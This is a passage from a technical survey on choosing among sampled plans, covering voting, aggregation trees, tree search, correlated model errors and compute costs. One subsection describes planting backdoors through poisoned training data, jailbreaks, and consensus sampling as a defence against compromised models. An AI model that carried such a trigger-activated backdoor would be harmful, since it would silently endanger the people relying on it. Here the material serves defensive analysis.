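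But the method chooses the heaviest branch at every fork, so it can still succeed when most whole plans fail. Suppose the same failures are spread evenly over four junctions. About 38% of the plans that reach each junction then go wrong there, and 62% continue correctly. If the correct plans stay together, the heaviest branch is correct all the way to the goal, although only 15% of the original plans are. The program would need enough plans, because only a few of the first batch would be left at the last junction. The published share of valid plans does not show which case applies in the ant maze.

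The rest of the proof is the usual result for majority votes. If the number of plans is odd and at least three, ε is fixed and below one half, and all sound plans fall into one node, the tree has a lower error rate than a single plan. These conditions are easier to meet in a narrow corridor than in an open room with many good routes.

### When the right plan is unusual

Voting removes rare plans whether they are infeasible or just unusual. This is a problem when a task requires something the planner seldom does. Jeon, Min and Park (2025), in *Tree-Guided Diffusion Planner*, tested the aggregation tree on several such tasks. In one, an agent in a maze had to pick up a piece of gold that lay off the shortest path to the goal, and in another, an ant-like robot had to visit four places in order of priority. They compared the tree with their own method and with best-of-n sampling that used a score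 measuring progress on the task. The table shows average scores, except for the ant task, where it shows the percentage of places the robot found.

| Task | Aggregation tree | Best-of-n by score | Jeon and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold in a maze, fixed goals | 10.8 | 21.1 | 43.7 |
| Gold in a maze, varied goals | 15.9 | 44.9 | 72.4 |
| Four places in an ant maze | 12.4 | 61.3 | 66.1 |
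| Stacking blocks in a set order | 60.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 |
| Choosing the better of two places for blocks | 34.7 | 35.7 | 66.8 |

The planner learned from recordings of mostly direct routes, so most of its plans miss the gold and the vote follows them. A few plans may pass close to the gold, and best-of-n can pick one of those. Sampling more plans makes the vote reflect the planner's usual behaviour more accurately, which doesn't help if that behaviour is wrong. In the ant maze, going from 32 to 256 plans left the vote at about 11%, while best-of-n improved from 54% to 69%.

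On block stacking, where the usual behaviour is mostly right, the aggregation tree scored well above a single Diffuser plan (51.5). The gain was close to the one Feng and colleagues reported on their own stacking tasks. This supports their original finding, although best-of-n with a simple score did just as well as the tree.

Jeon and colleagues attribute the tree's weak results on long tasks to its limited depth, since it merges plans mainly near the current state. Limited depth probably contributes, but merging plans further ahead would not make more of the sampled plans take an unusual route. The tests also suit scoring particularly well. The gold task scored each plan by its actual closest distance to the gold, which avoided the errors of a learned critic. None of the tests counted infeasible actions, so a vote could still be the safer choice when the only available score is unreliable.

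Their own method also builds a tree, but without voting. It first draws a set of parent plans, steering them during denoising to differ more from one another. To make a child plan, it picks a random point on a parent, keeps everything before that point, then adds noise to the rest and denoises it again while steering toward a higher score. Finally, it scores all the parents and children and uses the best. This is a form of best-of-n in which some candidates share their beginnings. The child plans accounted for most of the gain on the gold task with fixed goals, where the average fell from 43.7 to 24.7 without them. In the ant maze, removing them made almost no difference to the number of places found.

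### Searching by score instead of counting votes

Monte Carlo tree search, a method best known from game-playing programs, uses scores to decide which parts of a tree to explore next. Yoon, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Monte Carlo Tree Diffusion for System 2 Planning*, applied it to diffusion planners. They divide a plan into a few long segments, for example five segments for 500 steps. The model removes noise from the early segments first, so the program can settle the beginning of a plan while the rest is still vague. Each node of the tree is one segment, and each round of the search has four stages:

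1. Selection: the program moves down the tree, favouring branches with a high average reward but giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried.
2. Expansion: it generates a new segment at the end of the chosen branch. It also chooses how strongly to steer that segment toward the goal, from no steering at all to strong steering.
3. Simulation: it completes the rest of the plan roughly by skipping most of the denoising steps, then calculates the plan's reward.
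4. Backpropagation: it adds this reward to the totals of the new node and all the nodes above it.

The search runs for up to 500 rounds and can stop early if it finds a successful plan.

Search differs most clearly from voting when good plans are rare. Suppose nine of the first ten plans run through a wall and one goes around it. Voting selects a plan that runs through the wall. A search whose reward penalises collisions gives the highest value to the branch that goes around the wall, and draws more of its next plans from there. If the reward ignores collisions and favours short routes, the search concentrates on plans that run through the wall, which is the over-optimisation problem from the previous section.

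In the mazes, the reward was higher for plans that reached the goal early, minus a penalty for physically impossible jumps between successive positions. It did not check plans against a map, so a plan that crossed a thin wall in small steps could score higher than a valid detour. The search therefore still relies on the diffusion model to avoid walls. For a robot arm moving cubes, Yoon and colleagues added explicit rules that come close to a feasibility checker. A plan received no reward if it moved several cubes at once, left one hanging in the air, put one where another already stood, or moved a cube with another on top.

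The table shows success rates in percent. "Best of many" draws complete plans from Diffuser independently and picks one using the same reward as the tree search. Both methods use roughly the same number of denoising steps. The tree search builds on the Diffusion Forcing planner.

| Method | Large maze, point robot | Giant maze, point robot | Giant maze, ant robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Diffuser plan | 44 | 0 | 0 |
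| Best of many Diffuser plans | 34 | 4 | 4 |
| Diffusion Forcing with replanning | 74 | 50 | 24 |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 98 | 100 | 94 |

The gap between 4% and 100% in the giant maze overstates the value of search, because the two methods use different models. Yoon and colleagues also changed Diffuser to steer toward the goal by distance instead of fixing the goal as the plan's last state. With the original technique, a single Diffuser plan succeeded 30% of the time in the giant maze, and choosing among many such plans might have done considerably better. For the ant, Yoon and colleagues also ran each task three times per random seed and reported the best result for every method.

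In a separate comparison of methods on the same model, tree search raised the point robot's success in the giant maze from 34% to 100%. When the model removed noise from all segments at the same rate, search raised success only from 8% to 18%. Search therefore helped mainly when the program could settle the early part of a plan first. A simpler search that kept the best candidate at each branch and never went back failed every time in the giant maze, even with 20 candidates per branch.

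Like sampling, search depends on what the model can generate. When the recordings contained only short trajectories, tree search with replanning succeeded in 90% of runs in the medium maze, compared with 76% for Diffuser with replanning. In the large maze, it succeeded in only 20%, to Diffuser's 34%. Yoon and colleagues attribute this to the short recordings, which limited how far ahead the search could look.

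A related method, CDGS, searches without a tree. It keeps a population of plans, repeatedly ranking them and removing the worst before denoising ends. Lee, Luo and colleagues tested it with the same diffusion model as CompDiffuser. In the giant ant maze, it raised success from 67% to 83% but increased planning time from 9 to 57 seconds. In the large ant maze, success fell from 89% to 63%. They observed that pruning tends to leave plans that all follow one route, and that it can only filter plans after averaging their segments has already spoiled them.

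## Voting, averaging and combining different models

The aggregation tree is one of several rules for combining candidates without scoring them. Simpler rules take a majority vote, average the candidates or pick the most typical one, and each can fail when good plans differ. The combined candidates can also come from different models, which helps if the models make different mistakes.

### Majority voting

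Majority voting only works if different samples can give the same answer. A program can count how often a language model answers 42 to a maths problem, but two sampled robot paths are practically never identical, so the program has to group similar paths first, as the aggregation tree does. In *RoboMonkey*, Kwok and colleagues voted only on whether the gripper is open or closed, the one part of a movement with two possible values. For position and rotation, they used the fitted Gaussian described earlier.

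As the number of samples grows, the vote converges on the model's most frequent answer, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%. The table shows how often each answer wins the vote, with ties broken at random.

| Samples | A wins | B wins | C wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 20% |
| 100 | 71% | 28% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 97% | 3% | under 0.1% |
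| No limit | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Voting over many samples raises the model's success rate from 40% to 100% if A is correct, but lowers it from 35% to zero if B is correct. With five samples, B still wins as often as it did with one, so a trial that small would miss the problem. If the gap between the top two answers were one percentage point instead of five, the vote would need about 25 times as many samples.

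This also explains why accuracy in the coverage section hardly improved when the number of answers per problem rose from 100 to 10,000, since most votes have settled by 100 answers.

Voting can still beat a learned scorer when the model's most frequent answer is usually right. In *Best-of-∞*, Komiyama, Oba and Oyamada (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model, answer each problem of a 2025 maths competition five times. A majority vote over the five answers was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a random pick, 80.0% for the best of three learned scorers, and 82.9% for a language model that compared the answers in a knockout tournament. Picking a correct answer whenever the five included one would have scored 91.0%.

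### Averaging and picking a typical plan

Averaging reduces small random errors. If 16 plans follow the same route and each independently strays from it by about 4 cm, their average strays by about 1 cm.

The average of feasible plans can be infeasible. Suppose a robot has to get past a round obstacle with a radius of 1 metre. One path passes 1.2 metres to the left of the obstacle's centre (−1.2) and another passes 1.2 metres to the right (+1.2). Both are safe, but their average runs through the centre. An uneven split rarely helps, because if a share w of the plans goes left, the average passes at 1.2(1 − 2w), which clears the obstacle only if more than 11 in 12 plans take the same side.

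Averaging is safe if the feasible plans form a convex set, meaning that any blend of two feasible plans is also feasible. Plans that stay within a speed limit or a straight corridor meet this condition, but routes on opposite sides of an obstacle don't, because their average can run into the obstacle. *Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) shows the same problem with averaging in a trained model. An agent starts midway between goals on opposite sides. With a diffusion model, it moves toward one of them, but with a model limited to a single Gaussian, it barely moves because the model learns the average of the opposite directions.

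A program can avoid creating new defects by returning one of the candidates unchanged. The medoid is the candidate x_i with the smallest total distance to the others,

Σ_j d(x_i, x_j).

In language processing, choosing the candidate with the smallest average distance d from the others is called minimum Bayes risk decoding. It minimises the expected error if the other candidates stand in for the unknown correct answer. If d is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, the rule is the same as majority voting. If d is the squared distance, the rule picks the candidate nearest the average.

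With one path at −1.2 and one at +1.2, either choice is safe. But if the model has also sampled a defective plan, that plan can be the medoid. Suppose five paths pass at −1.2, −1.2, 0, 1.2 and 1.2. The path at 0 hits the obstacle, but it is the medoid because its total distance to the others is 4.8, compared with 6.0 for each of the safe paths. Diffusion planners may be especially prone to this because their stray samples tend to fall between clusters of good ones.

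Grouping the candidates first avoids the problem. In *Dynamic Execution Commitment of Vision-Language-Action Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw eight short sequences of robot movements, group those that lead to similar positions, and take the medoid of the dominant group. Their rule favours groups that are both large and compact. In the example with five paths, it would pick one of the two pairs and ignore the path between them.

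Chen and colleagues use agreement to choose a draft sequence, not as proof that the sequence is correct. They then regenerate each movement with the others held fixed, and the robot executes only the opening movements that come out nearly the same. This tests consistency, so it wouldn't catch a mistake that the model makes every time.

Another way to avoid the gap between groups is to pick the candidate with the most close neighbours. *KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) did this with Diffusion Policy, a diffusion model that generates short robot trajectories from camera images. At each decision, the model drew 100 trajectories. The program placed a small Gaussian bump around where each one left the gripper after eight movements, then chose the trajectory where the bumps added up to the highest density.

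The table shows average success rates over ten combinations of simulated task and training data, for two versions of the model.

| Choice from 100 trajectories | Convolutional network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 84.9% | 79.3% |
| Highest density | 88.2% | 81.2% |
| Lowest density | 71.6% | 71.3% |

Chance would not easily produce a gain as large as the convolutional network's over 1,000 episodes, but the transformer's gain is less certain. The last row shows that unusual trajectories are worse on average in these tasks. In hanging up a tool, the task that needs the most precision, choosing the least typical trajectory with the convolutional network succeeded only 7% of the time.

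The method worked less well when Rosasco and colleagues compared whole trajectories instead of their end points. With the convolutional network, it succeeded 84.2% of the time, no better than a random choice. They attribute this to the high number of dimensions, in which 100 samples are too few to estimate density. This problem would be worse for plans with hundreds of steps. They also note that a robot in trouble sometimes needs an unusual movement to recover, which the method would discard.

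### Voting among the winners

*Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines best-of-n, which selects an answer only by its score, with voting, which selects the most common answer. It builds on the fact that best-of-n can produce a different winner each time a new set of samples is drawn for the same problem. In one test, best-of-64 found the right answer between 10% and 90% of the time on about 175 of 500 maths problems. Whenever the right answer is the most frequent winner, a vote among many winners would find it almost every time.

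Running best-of-n many times would be expensive, so they reuse one set of answers:

1. Draw N answers and score each one once.
2. Pick m of them at random, allowing repeats, and note which has the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2 thousands of times and return the answer that wins most often.

The subset size m has to be much smaller than N. If m = N, the answer with the highest score appears in about 63% of subsets and is chosen in all of them, so the method gives the same result as best-of-n. With N = 128 and m = 11, which is close to √N, that answer appears in only 8% of subsets.

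The method amounts to a vote in which answers with higher scores count for more. The answer with the r-th highest score wins a share

((N − r + 1)/N)^m − ((N − r)/N)^m

of the subsets. Suppose the top answer is wrong, but the next five agree on the right one. With N = 128 and m = 11, those five win 33% of subsets, against 8% for the top answer. Best-of-n would have chosen the wrong answer.

Rakhsha and colleagues tested three small language models with two scorers on five sets of problems. Their method beat best-of-n in 25 of the 30 combinations. The table shows accuracy in percent for one model and scorer with 128 answers per problem. "Weighted vote" adds up the scores for each distinct answer and picks the one with the highest total.

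| Problems | Best-of-n | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 64.0 | 66.4 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| Multiple-choice maths | 66.1 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 69.3 |
| Multiple-choice chemistry | 49.0 | 52.5 | 53.1 | 56.5 |
| School maths | 81.0 | 80.4 | 81.3 | 82.9 |
| Common sense | 77.7 | 76.2 | 54.9 | 77.4 |

Much of the gain on competition maths comes from combining scores and votes in some form. Across six pairings of model and scorer, Majority of the Bests beat best-of-n by 2.5 to 11.4 points, but beat the weighted vote by at most 2.5. But the weighted vote is riskier, as its result on common-sense questions shows.

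The method helps most when the model and scorer are good enough that the right answer wins more subsets than any other answer, but not so good that it wins nearly all of them. It can do worse than best-of-n when the scorer is accurate and right answers are rare. If only one of 128 answers is right and it has the top score, best-of-n would choose it, but with this method it would win only 8% of subsets and could lose to a common wrong answer. For robot plans, the method also needs a way to decide which plans count as the same.

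### Mixing several models

More samples from one model can't correct a wrong favourite, but samples from a second model can. Suppose the right answer is R, and two models answer as follows:

| | R | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Second model | 40% | 15% | 45% |
| Equal mix | 40% | 30% | 30% |

Each model alone settles on a wrong answer, but combining the two produces the right one because their most likely wrong answers differ. If both models settled on the same wrong answer, combining them would not change the result.

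Komiyama and colleagues worked out how to weight the models. If model i has weight w_i and gives answer j with frequency p_ij, the vote over unlimited samples settles on the answer with the largest Σ_i w_i p_ij. The right answer wins if its total exceeds that of every wrong answer, and each of these conditions is a linear inequality in the weights. A standard solver can therefore find the weights that make the right answer win on as many problems as possible. With only one sample per problem, the best choice is to use the most accurate model alone.

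On the 2025 competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B would score 90.0% with voting over unlimited samples, and the weaker Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 would score 73.0%. The best weighted mix of the two reaches 93.3%. That is a gain of only one problem out of 30 over GPT-OSS-20B, and the solver chose the weights using the correct answers to those same problems.

A fairer test applied weights from the 2024 competition to the 2025 problems. Of 165 combinations of three models, the weighted mix matched or beat its best member in 106 (64.2%) and did worse in the other 59.

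### Why shared errors limit the gain

The benefit of combining models depends on how much their errors overlap. If n estimates each have variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

(σ²/n)(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The average of n estimates with equal variance and pairwise correlation ρ has the same variance as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent estimates. This number is called the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.1, 32 estimates have an effective sample size of 7.8, and adding more estimates can't raise it above 1/ρ = 10.

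*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) applies this formula to votes. If each voter is right with probability p, the variance of the share of correct votes never falls below p(1 − p)ρ. With p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the share has a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of about 14 points, even with unlimited voters. If the share is roughly Gaussian, the majority is wrong about 8% of the time.

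The formula also covers repeated samples from one model, which tend to be right or wrong together because some inputs are harder than others. Bay and Yearick's index of how much p varies is this correlation. At the values they found for maths problems (0.41 to 0.61), even unlimited samples on each problem estimate the model's accuracy over the whole set only as precisely as 1.6 to 2.4 independent samples per problem would.

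No rule for combining votes can remove the limit set by correlated errors. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, assuming that each voter's errors depend on an underlying variable that combines a shared difficulty with independent noise. If every voter is 80% accurate and these variables have a correlation of 0.5 between voters, the best possible rule with unlimited voters is still wrong 12% of the time, compared with 0.4% at a correlation of 0.1. They also show that the best team consists of the most accurate models when errors are independent, but that when errors are correlated, a weaker model that makes different mistakes can add more than a stronger one that repeats the same mistakes.

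#### Measurements on language models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest measurement of how often models make the same mistakes. It compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed among the wrong options. On a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

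Shared errors weaken voting. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger overlap on legal questions, where models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

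| Questions | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

On the legal questions, at least one model was right 98.4% of the time, so the problem was selection rather than coverage.

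The comparison with the best model is somewhat unfair to voting, because it assumes we know in advance which model is best. On the first set of sentence pairs, the nine models averaged 67.5%, so voting was 4.5 points better than picking a model at random. Some of the shared errors may also come from debatable labels, since the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and many questions divided them. Even so, when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Nine equally accurate models with independent errors would almost never all agree on a wrong answer.

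Some other figures exaggerate the overlap between models' errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three well-known language models had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But part of a forecasting error comes from the event itself, so two perfect forecasters who both gave 70% to an event that didn't happen would make identical errors. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) concludes that five models were worth 1.6 independent ones, but it measures agreement between votes rather than errors, so five models that were always right would count as one.

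All these measurements are on language models. Planners trained on the same robot recordings probably share errors too, and the copies of a world model discussed earlier shared most of their errors.

### Misleading inputs and poisoned training data

Repeated sampling only protects against errors that vary from one sample to the next. If a robot's map leaves out a wall, all the candidates rely on the same false map, and the proportion of sound plans might fall from 0.95 to 0.02. With 50 candidates, there is still a 64% chance that at least one avoids the wall. A vote would almost certainly reject that plan if the defective plans take similar routes. A scorer that uses the same map would have no basis for ranking it higher, but a checker with a correct map would find it.

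Poisoned training data can have the same effect. Someone who can alter the data might plant a backdoor by adding examples that teach a model to produce a harmful plan whenever a certain trigger appears, such as a particular sign in the camera image. The model behaves normally in tests without the trigger, but with it, nearly every sample may be harmful, and drawing more samples then makes a vote more likely to select the wrong plan.

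Comparing several models helps if only some of them have the fault. If one of three independently trained models has a backdoor, the other two will outvote it as long as they agree on a sound plan. But if all three use the same false map or learned from the same poisoned data, voting doesn't protect against the errors they share.

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) draw a similar distinction for language models in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. An attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in several models to defeat their method. Jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safety training, are harder to stop because one jailbreak often works on many models.

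### Consensus sampling

Consensus sampling returns an output only if several models could plausibly have produced it. The user has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The user also sets a maximum number of rounds, R. In each round, the algorithm

1. picks one of the k models at random and draws an output from it,
2. calculates how probable that output is under each of the k models, and
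3. accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these values divided by the average of all k.

If it rejects the output, it starts another round. After R rejections it abstains, meaning that it returns nothing.

Suppose there are three models and s = 2. An output with probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 has an acceptance probability of 0.09/0.10, or 90%. If one compromised model produces a harmful output 90% of the time and the other two each produce it 0.01% of the time, the acceptance probability is about 0.03%. The algorithm doesn't need to detect the harm, which matters when no inspection can reveal it, as with a secret message hidden in an image.

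Kalai and colleagues prove that the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. In any round, the chance of drawing and accepting a particular output is the average of its s smallest probabilities, which is at most its average probability under the s safest models. Adding this up over all unsafe outputs and R rounds gives the bound.

The guarantee is more useful for rare disasters than for ordinary planning errors. If the safe models each have a one-in-a-million risk, ten rounds keep the total below one in 100,000. If they each draw infeasible plans 8% of the time, the bound for ten rounds is 80%, which is too high to be useful. The guarantee also weakens if the user sets s too high. If s = 2 but only one model is safe, the algorithm is only guaranteed to be about as safe as an average that includes an unsafe model.

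#### When the algorithm abstains

The algorithm abstains often if the safe models rarely produce the same outputs. The chance of accepting an output in a given round is Z, the average of the s smallest probabilities the models assign to each output, summed over all outputs. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is therefore (1 − Z)^R. If two of three models are safe and their distributions overlap by 20%, Z is at least 0.1 whatever the third model's distribution, so the algorithm abstains at most 35% of the time with ten rounds. Getting this below 1% could take 44 rounds, and the extra rounds also loosen the safety bound.

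Kalai and colleagues tried consensus sampling on an image generator with 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were the ordinary generator, and the third hid a made-up credit card number in every image. Picking a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four rounds.

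This was an easy test, as they acknowledge. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely, and the third put all its probability on its own image. The formula predicts abstention rates of 50% with one round and 6% with four. The results are consistent with this, given how few prompts were tested. Even with no failures in 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%.

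Separately trained models may overlap very little, especially on long outputs. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap can shrink exponentially with length. If two models overlap by 90% at each step of a plan and the steps are independent, their overlap over 100 steps is about 0.003%. The algorithm also needs the exact probability of each output, which language models provide directly but diffusion planners don't. It would therefore be easier to apply to a short decision, such as which side of an obstacle to pass, than to a whole trajectory.

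*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less often. After R rejections, it abstains half of the time and otherwise returns one of the rejected outputs that came closest to acceptance. This weakens the protection, because if every draw comes from a compromised model, the variant can return a harmful output that the original algorithm would have withheld.

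## What each extra sample buys and what it costs

Drawing n plans and choosing among them takes roughly n times as much computing as drawing one. If generating a plan costs g, judging it costs j, and combining the results costs m, the total is

n(g + j) + m.

For a diffusion planner, g is the number of denoising steps times the compute needed to run the network once. The compute for judging, j, can be tiny, as with a small network that scores finished plans, or far larger than g, as with a large language model that analyzes each one. The compute for combining, m, is close to zero for best-of-n, which only finds the highest score, and larger for methods that compare plans with each other.

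### Compute and delay

The robot's waiting time usually grows more slowly than the total computation, because a graphics processor can generate many plans at once. Suppose the processor can generate up to 64 plans in one round, and each round takes 20 milliseconds. Then 64 plans take no longer than one, but 65 take 40 milliseconds. On real hardware the wait increases more gradually, and each extra plan adds to the electricity bill even when it doesn't lengthen the wait.

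Closed-loop planning repeats all of this computation at every step. A simulated walking run lasts up to 1,000 steps, and Diffuser draws 64 plans at each one, for a total of up to 64,000 plans with 20 denoising steps each. Executing five actions from each plan before replanning would cut this to a fifth, but the robot would act on older predictions.

Whether another plan is worth the compute depends on p, the chance that a single plan is sound. If a perfect checker selects the final plan, adding one plan to a set of n raises the chance of success by p(1 − p)^n. Suppose a success is worth as much as the compute for 100 plans. The best fixed number of plans is then 6 for p = 0.5 and 32 for p = 0.05. For p = 0.005 it is zero, because even the first plan uses compute worth more than the plan returns on average. The largest budgets should therefore go to inputs of moderate difficulty, if the planner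 can recognise them.

### Larger batches for the aggregation tree

Feng and colleagues measured how extra plans affect scores with their aggregation tree, in which plans vote on each action. They used Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot hops forward, and averaged each score over 50 runs. The tree keeps some plans from earlier steps, so more plans vote at each step than the program draws.

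| Plans drawn per step | Plans voting on each action | Score | Gain per extra plan drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 74.0 | – |
| 8 | 13 | 77.4 | 0.49 |
| 16 | 24 | 80.7 | 0.41 |
| 32 | 49 | 82.6 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 96 | 84.5 | 0.06 |
| 128 | 180 | 85.2 | 0.01 |
| 256 | 359 | 86.2 | 0.008 |
| 512 | 668 | 86.9 | 0.003 |

The first 32 plans produce two thirds of the total gain. Going from 32 to 512 plans adds only 4.3 points, and a plan added between 256 and 512 contributes about 1/150 as much as one added between 8 and 16.

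Each score has a standard error of about 2, so the gains of 0.7 to 1.0 points from each of the last three doublings are well within the noise. Even the 4.3-point gain from 32 to 512 is only 1.6 standard errors of the difference. Some of that gain is probably real, since the last five scores would rise in perfect order only once in 120 times if those batch sizes were equally good, but the scores are too noisy to estimate its size precisely.

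Feng and colleagues chose 32 plans as their default, half the number the original planner generates at each step. Using all 64 would have required no extra sampling, and the 64-plan batch scored 1.9 points higher, though that difference is also within the noise.

Building the tree takes little time at the default batch size. On a consumer graphics card, sampling took 1.68 seconds per action in Hopper, and the tree added 0.06 seconds. Across three walking robots, the tree took at most 4% of the planning time. It used 17 of the program's roughly 5,500 megabytes of memory. Feng and colleagues did not report times for other batch sizes. If the tree's time grew in proportion to the number of plans, merging 512 plans would take about a second, which is no longer small compared with the sampling time.

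The sampling itself is the bottleneck. At 1.74 seconds per action, a full run of 1,000 steps takes 29 minutes.

### Making each sample cheaper

Using fewer denoising steps cuts the time but makes individual plans worse. Voting or selection may remove enough of the bad plans to make up for this.

Feng and colleagues combined the tree with warm starts, a technique from the original Diffuser work. Instead of beginning with pure noise, the program takes a plan from the previous step, adds some noise to it and removes that noise again. The old plan is usually still mostly right, so a few steps are enough. In a variation, the program starts from the heaviest branch of the tree instead. The tree chose the actions in both versions:

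| Denoising steps | Seconds per action | Score starting from earlier plans | Score starting from the heaviest branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.44 | 79.6 | 81.0 |
| 12 | 1.09 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| 8 | 0.76 | 77.2 | 82.4 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 71.2 | 79.6 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 58.9 | 64.8 |

The original planner scored 74.3 with 20 steps, taking 1.68 seconds per action. Starting from the heaviest branch, the tree beat that score with six steps in a third of the time, but scored well below it with four steps.

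Voting can fail this suddenly because it works reliably only while defective plans are a clear minority. Suppose a vote is taken among 60 plans and all the defective ones agree. If each plan has a 35% chance of being defective, defective plans make up at least half of the 60 about 1% of the time. If the chance is 45%, they do so 26% of the time. Something similar may happen between six steps and four, although nobody measured how many plans were defective at either setting.

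The table also leaves out warm starts without the tree and the tree with the full 20 steps, so it isn't clear how much of the tolerance for fewer steps comes from voting and how much from reusing a good earlier plan.

#### Training a faster sampler

Distillation trains a second model, the student, to do in a few steps what the original, the teacher, does in many. The student in RAPiD, the driving planner that picks from 32 candidates with a critic, learns to jump from a noisy trajectory straight to a finished one. Its training repeats the following steps:

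1. Take a recorded trajectory and add a random amount of noise.
2. Let the teacher remove a little of that noise.
3. Ask the student for the finished trajectory from the noisier version, and ask a slowly updated copy of the student for it from the slightly cleaner version.
4. Adjust the student so that its answer moves closer to the copy's.

A student that always gave the same answer would agree with itself perfectly, so Reddy and colleagues also train the student to recover recorded trajectories from very light noise. This teaches the student the right answer when there is little noise, and the agreement between neighbouring noise levels extends it to higher noise levels, up to pure noise. A third, small term rewards trajectories that the critic rates highly.

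To produce a plan, the student makes one jump from pure noise, adds a moderate amount of fresh noise to the result and jumps again. Reddy and colleagues tested other numbers of jumps on recorded traffic scenes in which the other cars react:

| Jumps | Driving score | Collision-avoidance score | Time for the jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.00 | 0.890 | 6.1 ms |
| 2 | 82.13 | 0.955 | 11.9 ms |
| 4 | 82.01 | 0.954 | 23.1 ms |
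| 8 | 81.90 | 0.952 | 45.3 ms |

Adding a second jump raised the score more than choosing from a large set of one-jump candidates. A single two-jump trajectory with no critic scored 79.20, higher than the critic's pick from one-jump trajectories. Further jumps gained nothing, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to training the student for a two-jump schedule. After two jumps, it was better to use extra compute on more candidates, since going from one to 32 added about three points. The score stopped rising beyond 32, and they suspect that the critic's overestimates cancelled any benefit from more choice.

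The complete student planner takes 18.4 milliseconds, including processing the scene, compared with 100.9 for the teacher. A car at 50 kilometres per hour travels 26 centimetres in 18.4 milliseconds and 1.4 metres in 100.9. The student produces all 32 candidates in one batch and processes the scene only once, so choosing among candidates adds little to the delay. PlanTF, which outputs a single trajectory, takes 4.5 milliseconds, about a quarter of the student's time, but it scored only 76.95 on the same scenes.

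### Stopping when one plan is good enough

A fixed number of samples wastes computing on easy inputs. With a checker, a program can draw plans one at a time and stop at the first sound one. It makes draw k + 1 only if the first k plans were all defective, which has probability (1 − p)^k. Adding these probabilities up to a limit of N draws gives the average number of draws:

(1 − (1 − p)^N) / p.

For a limit of 16, the results are as follows.

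| Sound-plan rate p | Average draws | Finds a sound plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 4.9 | 97.2% |
| 0.05 | 11.2 | 56.0% |
| 0.001 | 15.9 | 1.6% |

The success rate is the same as when drawing and checking all 16. The saving is eightfold for easy inputs but almost nothing for the hardest ones, where the program keeps failing until it reaches the limit.

Repeated failure is evidence that an input is hard. For the robot in the coverage section, half of all plans are sound in 90% of states, and only one in a thousand is sound in the rest. After nine failures, the robot is almost certainly in a hard state, and the chance that the next plan is sound has dropped below 1%. If a sound plan is worth 100 draws, the robot should stop drawing at that point. This rule uses an average of 2.7 draws per state and finds a sound plan in 89.9% of states, compared with 90.6% for drawing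 64 plans every time.

Drawing plans one after another takes longer than drawing them in parallel, and small batches are a compromise. With p = 0.5 and batches of four, the program draws 4.3 plans on average and needs a second batch only 6% of the time.

#### Stopping without a checker

If plans only have scores, the program has to decide whether to keep sampling for a better one. In 1979, the economist Martin Weitzman showed that the best rule for problems of this kind is to stop once the expected improvement from another draw is smaller than the penalty for making it. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each draw carries a penalty of 0.02 for the compute it uses. If the best score so far is z, another draw improves it by (1 − z)²/2 on average, which equals the penalty at z = 0.8. The program should therefore take the first plan that scores above 0.8. This takes five draws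 on average and yields an average score of 0.9, or 0.8 after penalties. The best fixed number of draws, six, yields an average of 0.74 after penalties.

The rule requires the distribution of scores for the given input, and it treats a plan's score as its true value. If the scorer overrates some defective plans, the program may stop at one of them.

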